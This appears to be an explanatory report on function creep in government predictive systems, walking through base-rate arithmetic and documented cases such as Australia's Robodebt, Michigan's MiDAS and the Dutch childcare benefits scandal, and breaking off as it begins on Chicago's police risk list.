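# Function creep in predictive systems: from investigative lead to detention, sanction and force

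## Leads, grounds for action and function creep

Governments use software to decide whom to look at first. Welfare agencies score claims for likely fraud, police forces match photographs and number plates against databases, border authorities screen passengers before they land, and armies rank possible targets. These tools are usually called predictive systems, although many only estimate whether something has already happened. Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one, without fresh approval. It matters most to the people in the database when a tool for choosing whom to investigate is used to choose whom to arrest, detain, fine or attack.

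The following case is invented, but its steps have real counterparts. A regional police force buys a program that combines arrest records, number-plate readings and phone contacts to give each person a score from 0 to 100. Everyone above 80 goes into a queue for analysts to review. They close most of the files because the high scores have ordinary explanations, such as a shared car or a cousin with a record, and send a few to detectives. Two years later the unit loses half its analysts and the queue backs up. A manager has the list sent directly to the screens in patrol cars, where the score appears as a red "high risk" label. A patrol stops a man for a broken tail light, sees the label and arrests him. The analysts' manual still restricts scores to intelligence purposes, but the patrol officers have never seen it.

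### From data to action

A lead is information an investigator uses to decide where to look, and it proves nothing by itself. A ground for action is information that officials treat as sufficient reason to arrest, detain, fine, cut off or attack someone. The score was a lead in the analyst's queue but had become a ground for action in the patrol car. Coercive action means detention, arrest, stops, sanctions, debt recovery, deportation or force imposed by the state. Probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires before an arrest, is one formal version of the line between a lead and a ground for action.

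The steps from data to action are much the same everywhere. The process starts with data that an agency has often collected for another purpose. A model or a set of rules turns the data into a risk score, a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to do, or to have done, something. Somebody then picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. The choice depends as much on staffing as on statistics, because a lower threshold catches more of the guilty but also produces more false positives, people flagged wrongly. A person may then check the flag before the agency acts.

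Under the European Union's scheme for screening air passengers, airlines supply booking data, and a national Passenger Information Unit compares it with police databases and "pre-determined criteria". *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes these criteria as algorithms for finding people whom the police do not yet know. An official has 24 hours to validate a hit. A validated hit becomes a "match" and goes to services that can check the traveller's identity or make an arrest at the airport.

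### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are guilty of the conduct the tool is meant to detect, so the base rate (the share of the population that is guilty) is 1%. Suppose also that the tool flags 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent.

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1,000 | 800 |
| Innocent | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,750 |

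Of the 5,750 people on the list, 800 (13.9%) are guilty. If inspectors checked 5,750 people at random, they would find about 58. The tool helps them find almost fourteen times as many for the same work, so an agency short of inspectors has good reason to use it. If the agency instead sends a penalty to everyone on the list, 4,950 of the penalties (86%) go to innocent people. Another 200 guilty people are not on the list and receive no penalty.

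People can call both the 5% and the 86% an error rate, which causes much confusion. The 5% is the share of innocent people whom the tool flags. The 86% is the share of flagged people who are innocent, and an official can judge how much to trust a flag only from this second figure. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool classifies about 95% of the population correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

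Stating the same result in odds separates the effect of the tool from that of the population it screens. In this population, the odds that a given person is guilty are 1 to 99 before any flag. A flag multiplies those odds by 16, the ratio of the tool's two flagging rates (80% and 5%), giving odds of 16 to 99, or a 13.9% probability, as before. If half of a group of suspects were guilty, the same flag would be right 94% of the time. In a population where one person in 10,000 is guilty, the tool would flag 8 guilty people and about 5,000 innocent ones for every 100,000 screened, and a flag would be right less than 0.2% of the time.

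The tool would have to be far more accurate before its flags alone could justify a sanction. Even under a fairly lax standard, where nineteen out of twenty sanctioned people are guilty, a flag would have to multiply the odds of guilt by 1,881 instead of 16 at a base rate of 1%. If the tool still caught 80% of the guilty, it could flag only 42 of the 99,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold helps, but usually by less than this standard requires, and the tool then misses more of the guilty. For example, a setting that flagged half the guilty and only 0.5% of the innocent would produce 500 correct flags and 495 wrong ones.

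The real figure for the passenger scheme is close to the invented one. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its 2022 ruling that the automated analysis falsely identifies five out of six of the people it picks out. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the scheme, but the figure came from the European Commission's impact assessment. Thönnes and Vavoula trace the problem to the base rate. The scheme looks for a very small number of terrorists and serious offenders among hundreds of millions of flight passengers a year, which makes very high false positive rates "a mathematical near-certainty". They write that the Court did not address the base rate or settle how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate. It relied on the manual check that follows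 the automated analysis.

Much therefore depends on human review, in which a person checks a system's output before anyone acts on it. The review is real only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree. In the worked example, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each file would need about 960 hours, or half a working year. If this reviewer correctly cleared nine in ten of the innocent people and wrongly cleared one in ten of the guilty, the list would then hold 720 guilty people and 495 innocent ones. It would be a far better lead, but about two in five of the people on it would still be innocent.

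Real reviewers may do much worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and a reviewer who always did this would pass along all 4,950 innocent people. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials who face thousands of false matches can engage with each one. They also describe selective adherence bias, which is harder to notice. Reviewers with this bias follow the machine when it agrees with their own stereotypes and overrule it when it does not. Because they sometimes disagree with the system, their records suggest that the review is working, even though the errors are concentrated on one group. Written rules seem to offer limited protection. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) cites Green's survey of forty-one policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that this oversight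 often gives no meaningful control and may legitimize the output.

### Koops on function creep

If a flag is worth much more as a lead than as a ground for action, it matters how a system moves from one use to the other and whether anyone notices. An unnoticed move of this kind is called "function creep", an old and loosely defined term. In *The concept of function creep*, Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) wrote that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops, a Dutch law scholar, began with the connotations of "creep", which include slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness, and asked what exactly is wrong when a system acquires new uses.

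Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". The proper activity is what the system is there to do. A transformative change is one of kind, such as the step from sorting files to triggering arrests, rather than one of amount, such as sorting more files. "Imperceptibly" means that the change looks like more of the same while it is happening. It is contestable because people would have reason to dispute it if they recognised it. For Koops, function creep differs from innovation because nobody sufficiently acknowledges the change as transformative, so the discussion it calls for does not take place. The term's accusing tone is useful because people can use it to point out the jump in an apparently smooth extension and demand the missing debate.

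A Danish case shows the boundary between function creep and open expansion. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces the national police DNA database from its start in 2000, when the law limited it to people charged with a short list of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate. In autumn 2000 the police on the island of Bornholm, who had a burglary problem, noticed that a new laboratory technique could extract a DNA profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt, and that burglars tended to leave butts and soft-drink bottles behind. They also found a loophole in the law, which barred them from registering a known burglar but let them register unidentified traces from any crime scene. So they stored the traces, took blood from people charged with burglary, and compared the two without entering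 the suspects in the database.

Other districts copied the practice. By 2004 the database held far more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined, and police in Copenhagen were collecting butts from raided hash markets to tie dealers to their abandoned stalls. In 2005 parliament voted to let the police register burglars, dealers and most others facing charges that carried prison sentences. That expansion was open and approved, but the expansion over the previous five years was function creep, even though it broke no rule. The new use was already routine by the time parliament voted.

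Function creep can occur even when parliament approves each step, as Swedish surveillance law shows. In the 1970s a terrorism act allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom the state wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year. A committee in the late 1980s considered going further but called more exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 parliament gave the security service a much wider preventive mandate, which the government defended by citing the old act as a precedent. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces this history and finds the same argument in each later reform. Each bill presented a change in kind as a small addition, which is the failure of acknowledgement that Koops describes.

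### Reuse without creep, and coercion without it

New uses are not wrong in themselves. Bøge and Lauritsen do not treat creep as necessarily negative, and use the word to describe how a technology spreads and changes in the process. In their Danish case, the first burglar caught through the new practice matched four stored traces and, after a wider investigation, faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. The purpose of the database had changed, but the match was still a lead, because it prompted the investigation that produced the charges.

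European data protection law also leaves room for reuse. Under the principle of purpose limitation, as *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains, whoever collects data must specify a purpose, and later processing must be compatible with it. The law allows a new purpose that is close enough to the original or has its own legal basis, such as the person's consent. It also treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible, given certain safeguards.

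Much also depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Dedyaev compares two American welfare systems that rest on the same class of predictive model. Los Angeles County uses its model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so a false positive costs the county some money. Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud in unemployment benefits and falsely accused tens of thousands of recipients, who suffered the consequences. The base-rate arithmetic is the same in both places, but a list on which most names are wrong can still be a good way to hand out assistance.

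*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, raises a sharper objection, to the concept itself. It argues that algorithmic systems are built in a way that leaves them open to repurposing, so creep is how they normally operate. On this view, calling creep an exception suggests that someone controlled the system in the first place. The essay also describes a case that Koops's definition does not cover. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The workers were in real danger even though no system had changed what it did and, according to the programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data.

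Kornweitz is persuasive about how easily systems change use, but the case for giving up the distinction is less persuasive. One of the essay's examples is a study in which Obermeyer and colleagues reanalysed a health risk score and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones. Kornweitz counts this as a productive use of function creep. Yet the researchers published what they had done, so Koops's test of acknowledgement distinguishes their work quite well from a list that is quietly introduced into patrol cars. Koops's remedy also assumes that systems will change. Kornweitz quotes the advice that those in charge should assess a system regularly and, where its use has shifted, argue openly that the new use fits the system's purpose and take measures to make it more acceptable.

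Some systems never went through function creep. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, describes an "inverted function creep" in which designers aim for the widest possible use from the start and collect data under the broadest possible terms. The police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, was an instrument of coercion from the beginning, with no earlier, milder purpose to compare it with. MiDAS is harder to place. Its job was to detect fraud before, during and after the false accusations, and Dedyaev argues that "function creep" does not capture a system that keeps its purpose while its balance shifts from supporting people to controlling them. Agencies can count the money they save and the violations they detect within a budget cycle, but prevented crises are hard to report, so routine political pressure favours control. A single administrative decision switched MiDAS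 on in Michigan, and undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

### Four routes from lead to ground for action

A lead can become a ground for action in four ways:

1. An agency removes a human step. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts from mismatches in income data that officers had previously looked into by hand.
2. The output reaches a new user with coercive powers. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock, a company that runs number-plate cameras, so it got local police to search Flock's data on its behalf, as net.wars' *Negative externalities* recounts from a report by 404 Media.
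3. Someone changes the threshold or the recommendation. In 2015 Sweden replaced the test for preventive surveillance, "particular reasons to assume" that a person would commit a serious crime, with one of "significant risk", and set it lower still for members of suspect organisations.
4. Officials treat a lead as proof. Police in the United States have arrested people on a face recognition match and little else.

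The hypothetical police force took all four steps. It removed the analyst from the process, gave the list to officers who could make arrests, and replaced a number with a red label. A patrol then treated the label as sufficient grounds for action.

Each route causes harm in a different way. A new user often applies the system to a new population with a different base rate. When EU countries set out to link their police DNA databases, their national profiles overlapped only in part. Bøge and Lauritsen report that partial comparison across a much larger number of searches could lead to false positives, so geneticists first had to agree on a common set of markers. Lowering a threshold does not change the system's stated purpose. Naarttijärvi calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks", to distinguish them from function creep proper, and expects them to draw less political attention because they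 are so technical. Treating a lead as proof requires only a change of habit, without any new rule or software, and may leave no document.

A use restriction is any rule, contract term or technical barrier that limits what a system's output may be used for, and restrictions can also weaken step by step. Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained the power to tap cross-border cables in 2008 on the understanding that the police could not direct its searches. In 2013 two police bodies gained the power to direct searches, on condition that they received nothing on matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 a new rule replaced that condition, allowing them to receive such intelligence but not to use it in criminal investigations. Outsiders would find it much harder to verify how the police use intelligence than whether they receive it.

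### What outsiders can find out

Knowledge of these systems comes from people with different levels of access to them. Official inquiries can compel documents and testimony, which makes them the best source on who decided what, but they usually come years late and only after a scandal. Evaluators and auditors may get the scores and outcomes, and can then calculate figures like those in the worked example. They need the agency's cooperation, and many assess only how accurate the score is, not how officers use it.

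Court records contain sworn statements that the opposing side has had a chance to challenge. They cover only people who learned that a system had flagged them and could go to court, so they can establish that something happened but are little help in estimating how often. For secret military and security systems, leaked files may be the only evidence. The leaker chose what to take, the files may lack context, and the government can deny everything without releasing its own files.

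Of these sources, only experiments can isolate the effect of a score on a person's judgement, though participants often have less at stake than a real officer. Court rulings and statutes are public and set out exactly what officials may do, but they contain little about what officials actually do. Contracts and usage policies (the rules AI companies set on what customers may do with their models) have the same weakness, and governments often withhold the contracts. Almost none of these sources include files that an analyst opened, checked and closed, so even a long list of cases in which a lead became a ground for action does not give the rate at which this happens.

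## Official inquiries: welfare fraud checks that became automatic debts

Welfare agencies provide some of the best-documented cases of a lead becoming a ground for action, because several governments later had to explain their actions. Australia set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry independent of the government, to examine the Robodebt scheme. The Dutch parliament questioned ministers and officials under oath about the treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits. In Michigan, the unemployment agency reopened its fraud findings and published how many it had reversed. Each case began with a routine check for overpayments.

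### Robodebt before and after 2015

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients declare themselves. Employers separately report wages to the tax office, and may give only a total for the financial year. For years the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures to find people it might have overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described the old procedure in the overview of its final report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. Staff picked the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

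Robodebt kept the income comparison but dropped most of the investigation. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, about fourteen times as many as staff would have reviewed at the old rate. Each recipient would get a letter and have to go online to explain the difference. If the recipient gave no explanation, or one that did not account for the difference, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in question and raised a debt wherever the resulting income was too high for the benefit paid. The department wanted to involve as few staff as possible because the predicted savings depended on it.

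Robodebt matched welfare records against tax data and divided people's reported income evenly across fortnights. It used no machine learning and did not estimate how likely anyone was to owe money. Staff had previously chosen the most promising files, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money. Under Robodebt, the department pursued weaker mismatches, where real overpayments were presumably rarer, and also stopped checking them.

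Services Australia, the department's successor, lists the scheme's several names in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The PAYG Manual Intervention Process began as a pilot in 2015 (PAYG, or pay-as-you-go, is the Australian system for deducting tax from wages). Employees still handled these cases, but they raised debts from the tax data when a recipient did not reply. The Online Compliance Intervention moved the exchange to a website, first for about 1,000 people and then, from September 2016, with 20,000 letters a week. The department then contacted as many people in a week as it had once investigated in a year. It paused this version in January 2017 after a public outcry and later resumed it. Two more versions followed, Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income, and averaging continued until November 2019.

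The harm began before the process was fully automated. In the 2015 version, an employee still handled the file but no longer had to check with the employer before the department claimed the money.

### How averaging creates a debt

For example, a worker might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, lose the job, and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully declaring zero earnings. The employer would report A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over all 26 fortnights.

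| | Real pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight | Income declared for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None required |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 |

On these figures the worker seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every benefit fortnight. Under an invented rule, simpler than the real one, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 should then receive only A$150, so the program would record an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The department also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435, although the worker owes nothing.

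The employer's total and the arithmetic were correct, but the method assumed steady pay. That assumption is reasonable for someone in the same job all year and wrong for most people who move in and out of work. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge held that this should have been obvious to the officials and ministers in charge, since many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent jobs. People claim unemployment benefits because their income has stopped, so the method was least reliable for the group to which the department applied it.

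The department could have prevented the error by asking the employer for the dates of the job. The same A$26,000 would then have come to A$2,000 in each fortnight worked and nothing afterwards. The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

### The burden of proof

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Before 2015 the department had to gather evidence that a debt existed, but under the scheme it asserted a debt and the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Officials defended the scheme by saying that recipients could correct the figures. But the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

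The department also made it hard to reply. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. Letters went to the last address on file, which for former recipients could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the Commission's conclusion from those pilots that, at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would probably lead to inaccurate debts. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

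Failure to reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who do not. If 60% of both groups fail to reply, a missing reply doesn't change the odds that someone owes money. Some of the people who did not reply had moved house, some did not understand the letter and others thought their dealings with the agency were over. Replying could also lead to a false debt. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, but the department had not warned them that it would then average it.

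The department quickly enforced the debts by deducting money from current benefits, sending debt collectors after former recipients and taking tax refunds. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector.

### Who decided, and who objected

Officials at the Department of Human Services devised the Robodebt scheme in late 2014 and early 2015, under a government that had put cutting debt near the top of its manifesto. On 12 February 2015 they submitted it to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, who had recently promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Morrison approved further work eight days later, and a Cabinet committee accepted the proposal on 25 March. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

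In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The February submission acknowledged that the scheme would need new legislation. The Cabinet version omitted averaging, stated that no legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing that document.

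Function creep often goes unacknowledged because no one is paying attention. But in this case, the people who wrote the proposal described a new practice as the old one, and ministers and departments still insisted in 2017 that nothing had changed.

Data protection rules did not stop the change either. The tax office may pass on income data for administering social security law. The Royal Commission doubted that the tax office could have satisfied itself that its disclosures served this purpose without knowing what Human Services did with the data, and it found that Human Services had not been open about that. The Commission saw a serious question over whether the disclosures were lawful.

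After the mass mailing began, newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, explained the averaging error to the responsible minister in December 2016. A whistleblower from the agency said that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence recipients had already supplied. Managers counted completed reviews and savings. The Commission found that their briefings to the minister in 2016 left out staff concerns and system problems.

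The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, came closest to stopping the scheme. In early 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice and received a new opinion that supported averaging. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report in response to critics, which helped prolong the scheme.

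Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge decisions, also ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed each ruling in the individual case and did not appeal, but it kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so others could not rely on them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The departments did not have the opinion finalised or act on it.

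Two Federal Court cases forced a decision. In the first, brought by a woman named Masterton, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which avoided a ruling on the method. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, Amato, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

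### The cost of Robodebt

The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) said the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the government cancelled the averaged debts wholesale. The harm to people is no easier to total. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide, and the Royal Commission found that these deaths led at most to reviews of individual cases.

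The first class-action settlement, in 2021, added A$112 million to the refunds. The judge who approved it saw little sign that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and recalled the saying that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission's hearings then produced evidence the court had not seen. In June 2026 a second judge set aside the first settlement, allowed a new claim for misfeasance in public office (the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power) and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than the government had expected the whole package to save.

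Few individuals have been held accountable. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found corrupt conduct by two: Withnell, and Serena Wilson of Social Services, who had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found none by the other four, including Morrison. Neither Withnell's nor Wilson's case went to prosecutors, because the key admissions came from the investigation and were not admissible in a criminal trial.

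### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan had made the averaging error before Robodebt began. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, at a cost of $47 million. The system compared claims with other records, identified suspected fraud and, in most cases, issued the fraud finding and the penalty without an investigator. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, that point to a fault in importing data. As a result, the system often accused people on incomplete information.

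The agency stopped making decisions automatically in August 2015 and returned them to trained staff. It then reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The numbers in the last column come from the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approx.) |
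|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The 85% is the share of the computer's accusations that were overturned, and it is strong evidence because the agency was reporting its own failure. An earlier, better-known figure of 93% came from a partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered before the agency had checked all the cases.

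Both percentages refer to findings of fraud, and fraud requires intent. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, MiDAS had counted wages in weeks when the claimant had not earned them. A data mismatch may well reveal an overpayment, but it is almost no evidence of intent, and the system went directly from a mismatch to a finding of fraud.

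The investigators' work may not explain the gap between 85% and 44%, because the agency did not assign cases at random and the ones it passed to staff may have differed from the start. Only an experiment could rule that out. The 44% failure rate is troubling by itself, since a person had worked on each of those cases.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement to one practice, averaging wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits for eight weeks would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including those eight. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Investigators who used the averaged figure could not see the error unless they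 asked the employer for weekly records, which employers were often slow to provide. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer provided the records, which put the burden of proof back on the state. Some of these reversals may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than a false accusation.

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of all the fraud findings from the period, so they could have revealed only a small fraction of the errors. Unclear notices may partly explain why so few people appealed. A state audit in April 2016, which FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) summarised, concluded that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud.

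The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

Michigan's review measured errors but did not examine who had chosen to automate the fraud decisions, or why. Australia's Royal Commission traced the decisions behind that country's scheme almost email by email, but could not determine what share of the debts were wrong.

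### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the Dutch tax authorities' risk classification model, which scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Officials used high scores to choose applications for manual checks, which is the proper use of a lead, and the computer did not issue the demands. The severity came from how officials responded when they found something.

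From 2012 onwards, according to NL Times (2020), the authorities treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution to the cost. The authorities stopped payments without giving reasons and demanded back what they had already paid. As officials applied the rule, a parent who had received €9,000 and paid €900 of a required €1,000 contribution could owe the full €9,000, although a proportionate correction would be small.

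Under such a rule, the choice of whom to check determines which families are ruined. For example, if two groups of 100,000 families each make a small mistake on 20% of their forms, and the model sends 10% of the first group and 2% of the second for checking, officials will find 2,000 mistakes in the first and 400 in the second. Every finding is accurate, yet families in the first group are five times as likely to lose everything, although they made no more mistakes. The results will also seem to confirm that the first group deserves more attention.

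Dutch authorities treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the benefits office had processed nationality data unlawfully, including by using Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator in its risk model. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. It is hard to establish how much of the harm began with a risk score, since officials also opened files on parents after investigating entire childcare agencies.

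The tax administration kept a separate blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (fraud signalling facility), from 2013 until early 2020. Staff used it to record signs of possible fraud, and it eventually listed more than 270,000 people. An entry was at most a lead, and many were wrong or out of date. But staff elsewhere in the administration could see the list, and people on it could be refused a payment plan or help with restructuring their debts. A family ordered under the benefits rules to repay several years of childcare money could therefore lose the chance to pay in instalments because of an unproven suspicion. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the administration €3.7 million for the blacklist.

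In December 2020, a first parliamentary committee determined what had happened in the Dutch child benefits scandal, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters and that each family had been promised at least €30,000. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) referred to tens of thousands of parents.

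A second committee asked why it had happened. It held 40 public hearings and reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024). The committee concluded that legislation had erased the difference between fraud and mistakes while making recipients responsible for the accuracy of complicated forms. Budget cuts had led agencies to justify enforcement with business cases, so money recovered from benefits became a reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none. Agencies also shared unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores, which made the consequences worse for the people affected.

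The committee also blamed parliament for passing flawed laws and pressing for toughness, and the administrative courts for failing to protect people despite knowing what the policy was doing to them. The highest administrative court supported full repayment until October 2019. These courts were hearing individual families' cases, whereas the court in The Hague that struck down SyRI, a different Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020 was considering a challenge to the whole system.

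### Fraud, savings and appeals

In all three places the agencies alleged fraud, or imposed a penalty that implied misconduct, using data that could not prove it. This had practical consequences, because people could be punished for mistakes that only needed correcting. Australia's 10% charge depended on the person having broken a duty to report income, and the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered what evidence this required. The Dutch national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told the second committee that the government used the word fraud for "anyone who makes a misstep", according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

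The two inquiries that looked at motives both found that officials expected the checks to bring in money. Once a government has budgeted for the recoveries, every file an officer closes without a debt counts against the target, even if the officer was right to close it. This explains Robodebt, where the savings figure came before any proper evaluation of the pilot, better than it explains the Dutch case, where severe legislation and political pressure also played a large part.

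A successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the method in place, and nobody in charge treated a run of successful appeals as evidence about the method. To address this, the Royal Commission asked the government to publish first-level tribunal decisions that matter for social security policy, and to have the agency bring significant ones to the attention of senior officials. It also proposed that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that a public body gain the power to audit such systems. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but in the two on automation the Commission had asked it only to "consider" new legislation and an auditor.

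### The limits of inquiries

Governments open inquiries after disasters, which limits what the findings can prove. Savings targets preceded Robodebt, but agencies whose data matching has never caused a scandal presumably have them too. Finding out whether the targets make such disasters more likely would require comparing agencies with and without them, including the many that have never faced an inquiry. The same kind of comparison would be needed for weak appeals, hasty launches and a minister's wish to look tough.

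The best available comparison is with Australia's own practice before 2015, when Human Services matched the same kinds of data for years without a national scandal. The main difference was that an officer investigated before the department raised a debt. This supports the view that removing the investigation caused the harm. It is weaker evidence that the old procedure was accurate, because nobody rechecked the earlier debts.

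Inquiries also depend on what people wrote down and are willing to admit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme quoted emails and briefing papers at length because it had so little direct evidence of what happened. Legal definitions also shape the results. In one instance, the Royal Commission found that an official had knowingly misled the Ombudsman or acted in a way that had that effect, but the anti-corruption investigators, who had to apply a statutory test, did not class the conduct as corrupt.

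Politics affects whether an inquiry takes place. Australia's came after a change of government, nearly three years after income averaging had stopped. The Dutch committee blamed every branch of the state, including the parliament that had appointed it, which makes its account more credible than one that blamed only a previous cabinet. But it could study only the affair that had become public.

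## Evaluations and audits: police risk lists and a detention score

The Chicago Police Department let outside researchers study its list of high-risk people while officers were still using it, whereas the Australian and Dutch inquiries had to reconstruct decisions from emails and testimony. Researchers used the department's records to compare listed people with similar people who were not on the list, and estimated how being listed affected them. Auditors examined who saw the scores and what the rules allowed those people to do. Academics also obtained case records from the US immigration agency ICE, whose detention software stopped recommending release in 2017.

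### How Chicago chose 426 people

The Strategic Subject List began as an attempt to prevent murders. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model with funding from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. Earlier studies had found that people whose associates have been killed are more likely to be killed themselves. The first version therefore scored people with arrest records by how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims, and how many such victims were one step further away, through a shared associate. Recent links counted for more, and each extra link raised the score by more than the one before. For people with many links, the formula gave odds of being killed thousands of times those of the general public. The designers did not trust such large numbers and capped the score at "500+".

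The score estimated a person's risk of being murdered. Neither input recorded whether that person had ever hurt anyone.

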